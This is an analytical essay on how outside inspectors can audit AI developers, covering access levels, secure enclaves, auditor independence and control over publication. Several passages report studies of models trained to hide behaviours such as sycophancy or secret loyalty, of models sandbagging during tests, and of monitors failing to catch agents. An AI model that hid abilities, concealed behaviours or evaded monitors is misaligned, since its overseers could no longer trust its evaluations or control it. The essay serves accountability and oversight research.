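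None of this would help if Calder's permissions were too generous. If Calder had approved unrestricted internet access for Wren, the claim could be true even while Wren attacked someone else's servers. Pell should therefore both judge the permissions and check whether Wren kept to them.

### What each kind of access adds

In early 2024 outside auditors of the leading models mostly had black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave several reasons why this was not enough. Nobody can try every possible input, so testers find mainly the faults they think to look for. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase sets off. They also can't examine a model separately from its filters. And a developer that knows the tests can correct the tested answers without fixing the underlying fault.

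With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to break a safeguard, instead of guessing. The auditor can also look inside the model for the causes of a behaviour, or train it a little further to see whether it has a hidden dangerous ability. With outside-the-box access, such as access to code and training data, the auditor can trace a fault to the decision that caused it.

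*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because it shows how the system behaves. This access also exposes fewer secrets and works on any type of model. Even if a developer's documents describe an excellent filter, an inspector still has to send it a dangerous request to see whether it works.

Grey-box access falls in between. Suppose Wren gives a dangerous answer once in every thousand attempts. A black-box tester might need thousands of attempts to measure that rate, while a tester who could see the probability of each word could often estimate it from far fewer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that better access can prevent false alarms, because evaluators can find out why a result looks bad. It also counts time as a form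 of access. The EU's code of practice considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

### Tests of the auditors

Researchers have since tested the benefit of deeper access by planting faults in models and asking auditors to find them. The results are less favourable to white-box methods than Casper and colleagues might have hoped.

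For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. White-box tools helped with some of the models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations. One white-box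 method, which tried to push the model towards honesty, reduced the overall rate to 22.3%.

The investigator was a fairly small AI model, so human specialists might use the white-box tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. But the best black-box tool also lost most of its advantage on models that were trained on example conversations and then trained most strongly against confessing, and no kind of access was enough to solve the hardest cases.

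*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more adversarial test run by Britain's AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify them. After 160 person-hours of conversations, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. The internal measurements correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms, partly because the first team had trained some models to have odd habits, such as using double negatives.

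The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This helped them identify the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly. Training a sandbagger on one correct answer restored its full performance. However, some models that were not sandbagging also improved with training, so improvement did not prove sandbagging.

This matters less if the inspector only wants to know what a model can do. Pell could train a copy of Wren on a few correct answers and measure its ability without deciding whether Wren had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues tested only ten models, including five in a practice round, and real sandbagging may be harder to remove. Still, permission to train a model seems to add more to ordinary testing than seeing its internal activity does, at least with the tools now available.

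### People and documents

To find out who approved Wren's internet connection, Pell needs records and the people who made them. Full access to Wren's weights would not be enough. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo says auditors "need access to people, primarily," and thinks that auditors with a million documents can get no more done than auditors with none.

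A good engineer can show Pell in ten minutes which of Calder's five monitoring systems staff still use, and which alarm everyone has learned to ignore. METR described the setting that defeated Anthropic's monitors as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. An outsider would be unlikely to find such a setting by reading policies.

Chiodo exaggerates, though. An engineer's belief that Wren never had internet access is weak evidence without the network logs, so Pell should let the developer's staff explain where to look and then check what they say. Pell would also need inspectors with the right expertise. Chiodo argues that an audit team should include a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can examine that role's work.

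### What could leak

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks of giving outsiders access: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, ways round its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. The list comes from workshops that RUSI, a British defence think tank, held with support from Google. It is based on the judgement of 39 experts rather than on actual leaks.

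The theft of Wren's weights would probably do the most damage, but most inspections don't require handing them over. Pell can question Wren through an API while the weights stay on Calder's servers. Deeper access is riskier. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues note that researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words. Access to internal activity and training signals could reveal more. A dishonest evaluator could also misuse a version without safeguards, for example to plan a cyberattack.

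Trade secrets are harder to contain because people can carry them in their heads. An inspector at Calder's offices may overhear a conversation about next year's product, or learn a way to improve agents and unintentionally pass it on when inspecting a rival. Calder already takes a similar risk with its own engineers, many of whom could join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues think inspectors could in some respects pose less risk than engineers if the limits on inspectors' future employment were strong enough.

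Courts can order disclosure even when everyone has kept their promises, as in the Capital One case. If Pell holds copies of Calder's incident reports and board minutes, a court might demand those too. Pell could keep fewer copies, but it would then have less evidence for its conclusions, and California will require registered auditors to keep their evidence for ten years. As a compromise, Pell could leave sensitive notes with an independent custodian. This would limit accidental leaks, though a court might still be able to order the notes released.

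### Protecting secrets on site

Calder could start with a secure room. The European Central Bank requires the banks it inspects to provide a lockable office, with workstations where inspectors can read files but not change them. Companies planning a merger use similar "clean rooms" for sensitive information. Calder could put the room well away from its product teams so that inspectors overhear less.

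Inside, Pell's staff would use Calder's computers and perhaps leave their phones at the door, as visitors do at American facilities that hold highly classified material. Calder's computers can block copying and record which files someone opens. But Calder could use this record to follow the investigation and prepare its answers. Brundage and colleagues don't want the company to be able to observe or influence auditors' tests, so the contract should at least limit who may look at the record, and when.

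Under the principle of least privilege, each inspector gets only the permissions that the task requires, through an account that expires automatically. Someone checking Wren's network permissions doesn't need the recipe for its training data. International nuclear inspectors are similarly limited to agreed points within a declared site. But if every extra file took two weeks to approve, Calder could stall an awkward inquiry without formally refusing anything.

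Calder could also screen what leaves the building. Research centres that hold health records check results before researchers take them away. In American patent cases, experts may have to read a company's source code on a secured computer at its lawyers' offices, and nobody may remove a copy. Screening could stop an inspector's notes from revealing how to defeat Wren's safeguards. But it would also give Calder an early look at the findings, so a security specialist trusted by both sides would be a better screener than the manager whose work is under review.

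Finally, Calder could vet the inspectors and have them sign nondisclosure agreements. Vetting may keep out a spy or someone with large debts. A nondisclosure agreement discourages careless talk and lets Calder sue over a leak, but it can't make leaked information secret again. Vetting also needs limits. Governments can reject individual nuclear inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets, but a developer with the same right might use it to reject the most demanding inspectors.

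All these measures have long precedents, so secrecy is a weak reason to refuse inspection altogether. It is a better reason to spend time on the arrangements, because Calder could combine the measures so strictly that inspectors would get little done.

### Inspecting from a distance

Remote inspectors can go beyond ordinary black-box tests. Under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, auditors send their own programs to run on the developer's servers. They can study the model's internal activity or train it further, but can't copy its weights. The main weakness is still that someone may steal the access keys, which can work for months after a leak. Evaluators therefore have to protect their own systems too. On 1 October 2026, UK AISI described recent security improvements to its evaluations and the work that remained.

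Another method, the secure enclave, protects both sides' secrets. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer's hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. Calder loads Wren's weights, Pell loads its secret test questions, and both approve the program that will run. The enclave releases only the agreed results, with a cryptographic record of which program produced them. Pell can test Wren without seeing its weights, and Calder can't train Wren to pass that particular test because it never sees the questions.

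*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that records audit results in a public register, where users can check that the model they are using is the one that passed. The prototype worked on Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could already download.

Trials with secret material came later. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried enclaves with staff from Anthropic and the British institute, but OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small experiment that used an open model in place of Anthropic's own. On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that two evaluators, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, where Brundage works, tested Gemini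 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The evaluators did not see the weights, and Google did not see the questions or the answers.

This was progress, but Flash-Lite is a small model, and running a fixed set of questions is one of the simplest things an inspector does. Other techniques are less mature. Calder could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the underlying data. Homomorphic encryption would let Pell run calculations on data that stayed encrypted. Charnock and colleagues conclude in their January paper that privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to use before evaluators can rely on them at scale. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluation methods that could inform voluntary standards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still finds a gap between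 the secure auditing tools that are possible and those in use.

Better cryptography would still leave some need for trust. An enclave can prove that a program searched Calder's logs correctly and found no breach, but it can't prove that Calder supplied all the logs.

### On-site and remote inspection compared

| Arrangement | Depth | Main security weakness | Maturity in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
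| Ordinary API | The model's answers, sometimes with its reasoning or word probabilities | Stolen login details; misuse of versions without safeguards | Routine |
| Programs run on the developer's servers | Internal activity and training experiments | Stolen login details, with more at stake | Feasible, but frontier developers seldom offer it in full |
| Secure enclave | Whatever the approved program calculates | Flaws in the hardware or the program | Pilots with small models |
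| On-site work | Live systems, records and staff | Inspectors may see, overhear or remember unrelated secrets | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI |

On-site inspection allows a deeper examination and gives Calder more control over computers and copies, but it exposes more information that nobody meant to share. Remote inspection keeps outsiders from overhearing office conversations, but a stolen access key could let in someone far more dangerous than the inspector.

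The type of access should depend on the claim being checked. To find out whether Wren can write attack code, Pell could work remotely, with permission to train a version of Wren that has no safeguards. An enclave would help if the questions themselves were secret. To check whether unreleased models stayed within their permissions, Pell should go to Calder's offices, because the answer depends on live systems, old records and what the engineers remember. A sensible programme would use remote tests for most work on models and save scarce on-site inspectors for questions about the company.

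Calder may still refuse some requests, occasionally for good reasons. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses without adequate justification, as financial auditing rules allow. They also want a fair process for settling disputes. If Calder withheld its logs for March, Pell should report that it could not confirm the claim for that month and that Calder had withheld the evidence, rather than report that it had found no breach.

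## Whether inspectors stay independent of those who pay and host them

An inspector may see everything at Calder and still write a more favourable report than the evidence supports. This could happen because Calder chose the inspector or pays the fee, because the inspector has grown close to Calder's staff, or because Calder controls what the inspector can publish. The best evidence is about who chooses and pays the inspector, and comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in India.

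### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a certified auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, while the average price of an audit was about 24,000 and a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 (about $200). Many auditors were therefore presumably making up some of their readings.

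Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories over two years. About half of the factories kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
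- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because very low readings were more likely to attract the regulator's attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cuts at the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

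Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. But Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

### When it pays to shade a report

Suppose the audit firm Pell is deciding whether to soften a report on Calder. It has a financial reason to do so if

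*V* > *p* × *C*

where *V* is what Pell gains by pleasing Calder, *p* is the chance that someone catches it, and *C* is what being caught would cost, including fines and lost clients. *V* includes any money Pell saves by skipping work.

If Pell expects $2 million in future fees from Calder, and thinks a harsh report would have a 50% chance of ending the relationship, *V* is $1 million. If an oversight body repeats one audit in five and always notices shading, the penalty must exceed $5 million to deter Pell. If it repeats only one in twenty, the penalty must exceed $20 million, which a small firm probably could not pay. Reducing *V* is easier. If Calder cannot dismiss Pell or change the fee it pays, Pell has little to gain from a soft report, and a modest penalty is enough.

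The Gujarat trial changed all three terms. Random assignment and fixed fees reduced *V*, repeat visits raised *p*, and the risk of losing well-paid work raised *C*. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat visits, for example, a factory could still bribe an auditor who had a generous fixed fee. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above what factories usually paid, but the extra travel and laboratory work cost about 26,000, so the higher fee did not by itself make an honest audit more profitable.

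For AI, *p* is the hardest term to raise. A college can repeat a pollution reading with the same instruments, but a second team would need the same access to repeat Pell's audit, and Calder might have changed Wren in the meantime. Two honest teams might also disagree about whether Calder's monitoring is adequate. Repeating narrow parts of an audit, such as a test on a saved checkpoint or a search of the same logs, would be more practical.

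Random assignment also requires enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, whereas only a handful of organisations can inspect a frontier developer's internal systems. But even a random choice among three qualified teams would stop Calder from picking the most lenient one.

### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit rating agencies have a similar problem, because a company that issues bonds usually pays the agency that judges how likely it is to repay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it is what one would expect if a larger *V* led to softer ratings.

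Governments have mostly let companies keep paying their own inspectors. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act created an overseer for America's company auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to their clients, but companies still choose and pay them. In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded rating agencies to take payment upfront, so a company could no longer withhold the fee after a bad rating, but it could still take its next bond to another agency. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

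### Dependence without a fee

Some AI inspectors refuse payment. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Companies have given it model access and free tokens (units of model use), which it also uses for research and engineering. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

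Even an inspector who charges no fee can lose independence if it needs a developer's permission to work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. None of the companies had a right to approve the final report, which METR considered a real improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and it says this affected the exercise. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

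Leaving out weak and marginal claims may just be good editing. A bigger problem is that METR let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the release of their non-public information. If a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing an alarming draft, readers would have seen a report on four companies without knowing that a fifth had taken part. An inspector should at least publish the list of participants at the start.

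Developers still choose who inspects them, as companies do in most of the third-party audit systems that Raji and colleagues compared. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds for rejecting someone, but it would be better if a person outside OpenAI could review rejections.

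### Working beside the people under inspection

Even if Calder had no power over an inspector's income or access, six months in its offices might affect the inspector's judgement. Critics of bank supervision call it cultural capture when inspectors gradually adopt the assumptions and loyalties of the people they inspect. For example, an inspector who eats lunch with Calder's engineers every day may come to share their view that a frequent alarm is harmless.

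*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is already too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that a financial auditor who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have a conflict of interest.

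Some research supports this worry. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If that were always true, better financial incentives would achieve little. The Gujarat trial is some evidence against a claim that strong, since the same firms reported more honestly once their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each factory, so the trial can't show whether inspectors who work beside a developer's staff for months would stay impartial.

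Griffin and Tang, in a study cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that one credit rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The difference between the two teams' judgements also predicted later downgrades. Closeness to clients may explain this, but so may commercial pressure, and the two are hard to separate in this study.

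METR's work at Anthropic is direct evidence that an inspector can remain willing to contradict its host, though it is a single case. After months of contact with the company, METR publicly disagreed with it about whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Subtler capture is still possible, because an inspector who shares the company's assumptions may never think to ask the most important question, and readers of the report would not notice the omission.

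Excluding everyone with friends at an AI company would probably leave too few qualified inspectors. A narrower rule could keep people off an assessment if they have a partner, close relative, housemate or recent colleague at the developer, and require the remaining inspectors to disclose any other ties. Teams could also include a specialist from aviation or banking who doesn't know the developer's staff and is more likely to question things that people in AI take for granted.

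### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation, or replacing inspectors after a fixed time, is a common way to keep them from getting too close to the organisations they inspect. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, America's stock market regulator, testified in favour of compulsory rotation for company auditors, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act.

Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation alone does little. An audit firm there could inspect the same factory for at most three years in a row, yet false reports remained common under the old payment system. Each new firm had the same reason to please the factory as the one before it. Rotation could still help with cultural capture, but new inspectors take time to learn a developer's systems. If this takes three months, inspectors on one-year terms spend a quarter of their time learning, compared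 with about 8% for those on three-year terms. Replacing two members of a six-person team every year would give everyone a three-year term and always leave four people who already know the systems.

A cooling-off period limits when inspectors can take a job with the company they inspect. An inspector who hopes to join Calder may not want to embarrass the people who will decide whether to hire them. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised. California's new audit law requires no such wait. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessments cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts.

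If METR's staff could not join any frontier developer for two years after leaving, some talented people might never join METR, because the field has so few employers. A one-year ban limited to the company they inspected, perhaps with some pay during that year, would address the main conflict of interest and deter fewer people.

### Who controls publication

Calder could weaken the report by deciding what to remove from it, even if it chose an excellent inspector, paid nothing and stayed out of the inspection. The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI handle such removals differently.

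| Arrangement | What the developer can remove or ask to remove | What the inspector can say about it | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic redacted material, and whether findings depended significantly on it | Anthropic could also redact descriptions of its redactions if they revealed sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Information from conversations with staff needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
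| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | No results about models that exist only inside OpenAI |

Anthropic had a broad right to redact and used it heavily. It told METR that the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, because helping every developer move faster could increase the risks METR was examining, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, since the same information has commercial value. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

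A case from August 2026 shows why readers need someone who has seen the unredacted version. In its public risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but readers could as easily have taken the statement to mean 1.2.

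Inspectors can also assess the redactions. In a March 2026 review, METR (2026) compared the public version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 with the original and judged the redactions on four criteria. This check is useful, but readers must trust METR about evidence they can't see.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason to be wary of that kind of trust. People can often rely on an accountant's opinion without reading the working papers because accounting has settled methods. Research on whether humans might lose control of AI lacks them, and Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop from judgements nobody else can examine. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Another qualified evaluator could therefore reach a different conclusion from the same material. A developer that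 won't publish the evidence could let a second group read it and publish its own short opinion, which would work like the repeat visits in Gujarat.

### Attestation and delay

OpenAI's attestation rule limits when Apollo can publish information from staff. Suppose an engineer at Calder tells an inspector that the team switched off a monitor for a week in May. If the logs confirm this, the inspector can publish it. If they don't, under a rule like OpenAI's, the inspector could publish it only if Calder formally confirmed it. If Calder declined, the inspector could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but could not publish what the engineer said.

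The rule is defensible because an engineer may be mistaken, and readers may treat a casual remark as established fact. NPR reported that OpenAI has a process for providing statements about things that assessors learn informally. But the rule gives the company the most control over what it never wrote down, including some of what an inspector most needs to report. A better version would let the inspector publish an unconfirmed account, labelled as such, if the company does not answer within a fixed period.

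Delaying publication can also be justified. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. If Pell finds a way to disable Calder's monitors, it shouldn't publish the method immediately. But the delay needs an end date, or Calder could hold up the report by leaving the problem unfixed. On that date, Pell could report that the weakness exists without revealing the method. In its four-company pilot, METR gave participants a draft only a week before the planned publication date, for notice rather than approval. A week is enough to correct mistakes but may be too short to repair a serious flaw.

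### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

On 18 September 2026, soon after several chief executives had endorsed embedded evaluation, more than 100 people signed an open letter setting out what it would need to be credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has signatories including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and staff of several evaluation groups, who would benefit from more access and secure funding. It sets out five conditions:

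1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or pay them according to their findings.
2. Developers bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the board without a filter. Redaction has a time limit and protects only critical interests in intellectual property, customer data, privacy, security and public safety.
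4. Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the developer's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

Anthropic and OpenAI each meet parts of this list. Each has brought in several evaluators, and Transluce can take disputes about access and redactions to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full report. But both companies fall short on redaction. "Non-public information" covers far more than the interests the letter would protect, and the ban on publishing results about OpenAI's internal models excludes some of the most important findings.

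Protection from retaliation is also weak. Transluce's published terms include no promise about lawsuits or future access. Transluce and OpenAI haven't settled the details of the larger assessment they plan for early 2027, so if Transluce publishes a damaging report on the pilot, OpenAI could offer it less access next time without breaking a contract. The two organizations could reduce this pressure by agreeing on the terms of the second assessment before Transluce finishes its report on the pilot. An inspector could also ask for a fixed minimum period of access and the right to explain publicly why an assessment ended early.

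The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard also sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The letter names Transluce, METR and SecureBio among the standard's early users. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, which should make different companies' terms easier to compare. But the letter lists METR's four-company pilot as an early use of AEF-1, so following the standard did not prevent a company from withdrawing silently. The forum accepts that such conditions still need to be more standardised and enforceable.

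### Assessors with something else to sell

The forum's rule against other significant business is hard to apply because many evaluators also sell products or advice. Goodfire's role at OpenAI is close to consulting, and it will use its own platform there. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer could still influence its judgment of OpenAI's work.

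An inspector may also have to judge its own product. If Pell sold Calder the software that monitors Wren, Pell would be reluctant to report that the software missed half of the incidents. Apollo Research advertises a product called Watcher on its website and has worked with OpenAI to stress-test training meant to prevent scheming. Neither fact shows that Apollo's current assessment is biased, but readers should know about both. Anthropic has similar questions to answer about Accenture, because a large consulting firm could have other business with a developer it evaluates.

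Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that AI assurance has no shared definition of a conflict of interest. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" now. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN wants accreditors to check auditors' impartiality, because paying for an audit will always create doubts about it. These admissions are somewhat more credible because both people work for companies that sell such services.

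A reasonable first step would be to bar anyone from inspecting a system they helped build or sell, and to require evaluators to publish how much money they receive from each developer. Banning evaluators from all other business with the developers they inspect would be cleaner, but it could drive small evaluators out of the market or make them rely on donors.

### Other ways to pay

Donations already pay for some inspection work. METR (2025) said each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Donors can act faster than governments and don't need a developer's approval. But they may lose interest, they may own shares in AI companies, and their concerns influence which risks get attention. Inspectors should therefore disclose their large donors as well as their clients.

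Publicly funded inspectors do not depend on clients or donors, but ministers can cut their budgets. Alternatively, the people who rely on an inspection could pay for it, as investors pay some rating agencies. A hospital group and its insurer might share the cost of examining Wren. However, once the results were public, other hospitals could read them without paying, so too few would contribute.

A compulsory levy on developers would avoid this problem. A separate body would collect the money, assign inspectors and pay them regardless of what they found. The Gujarat trial used a similar central fund, but the researchers raised the money themselves, so the trial does not show how well a permanent levy would work.

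The levy should depend on a company's size. The 168 inspectors in the earlier estimate would cost each of seven developers about £16 million a year, or roughly 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, at $1.30 to the pound. A levy of 0.5% of revenue would take $2.5 million from that company and $50 million from one earning $10 billion. It would cover all 168 inspectors if the developers' combined revenue reached about $29 billion. A company with little or no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., would pay almost nothing, so the law could set a minimum charge based on computing power.

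The fund would also need money to check the inspectors. Repeating a fifth of their work, as in Gujarat, would add at most £22 million a year to the £111 million for the inspections.

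## What makes a company act on a finding

Suppose a public levy funds the audit firm Pell, and Pell honestly reports that Calder's monitors don't cover the subagents that Wren starts. The report will change something at Calder only if the gap breaches a criterion that Calder accepts or must obey, someone with authority reads about it, a named person is accountable for fixing it, and Calder faces consequences for ignoring it.

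METR found a fault like this at Anthropic in March 2026, and Charnock and colleagues note that the company fixed it within 24 hours. But Anthropic had invited METR to look for such faults, and a one-day repair doesn't delay a launch. METR's public report describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused to fix the fault.

A harder finding can stall at any point. Without a criterion, Calder can reply that it never promised to monitor subagents. If only the team that built the monitors reads the report, the people it embarrasses decide how serious the gap is. If no particular person has to respond, everyone may agree that the gap matters and assume that someone else is closing it. And if delay has no consequences, Calder may keep postponing the repair until after the next launch.

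### What inspectors can inspect against

The easiest criterion is the company's own safety framework, because Calder can't easily call its own promises unreasonable. But Calder also decides how demanding those promises are. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise to use outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". A developer could go a year without inviting an outside evaluator, and an auditor would struggle to prove a breach. A bill in the New York State Legislature would have a state office decide how much access developers must give accredited verifiers. This would make the check more reliable, but the verifiers would still compare each developer with its own framework.

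International standards avoid this problem because the company doesn't write them. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 assurance practitioners and experts. Many of them thought the standard did little to show whether AI systems were any good. An auditor often checks only whether a process exists. Calder could assess the possible harms of Wren in one page or in 200, and either might pass. One interviewee said the gap between the least and the most a company could do was big enough to "build a Walmart" in. The standard is also so general that two auditors may interpret it differently. Some interviewees still thought an imperfect standard was a useful start, while others feared it would turn audits into a formality.

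Legal duties put more pressure on companies, because a breach can lead to a penalty. But a law may require a step without requiring a good result. Illinois will make developers pay for annual audits against frameworks they wrote themselves, and the EU's code lets signatories decide which risks are acceptable, though the AI Office can challenge their decisions. A law can also require the wrong test. Groves and colleagues' interviewees complained that New York City's rule for hiring software requires a test of bias but not of accuracy. Software that chose applicants at random would probably pass a bias test, even though it would be useless for hiring.

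Expert judgement can cover dangers that no rule anticipated, such as a new way for agents to hide their work. However, a favourable opinion may mean only that the expert saw nothing alarming with the access they had. Calder can also dismiss an unfavourable opinion more easily, since it can usually find another expert who disagrees. Pell could make its judgement harder to dismiss by agreeing with Calder beforehand on what would count as a failure, such as monitoring that misses more than one in ten planted examples of misbehaviour.

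Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use several of these criteria together, including company policies, regulations and the industry's best practice, and would let auditors define their own measures. If Calder met its own framework but fell well short of its competitors, readers would then learn both facts.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires audits of hiring software but leaves most of what follows to the company. An employer that relies heavily on software to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women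 is 0.7. Federal guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these documents in autumn 2023 as a job applicant might, for up to half an hour per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. Most of the sampled employers were companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the sample may not represent the whole city.

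These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its software influences hiring enough for the law to apply, so two companies can use the same product and only one may need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The paper's title refers to this uncertainty, since an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt, unaware of the law or hiding a bad result.

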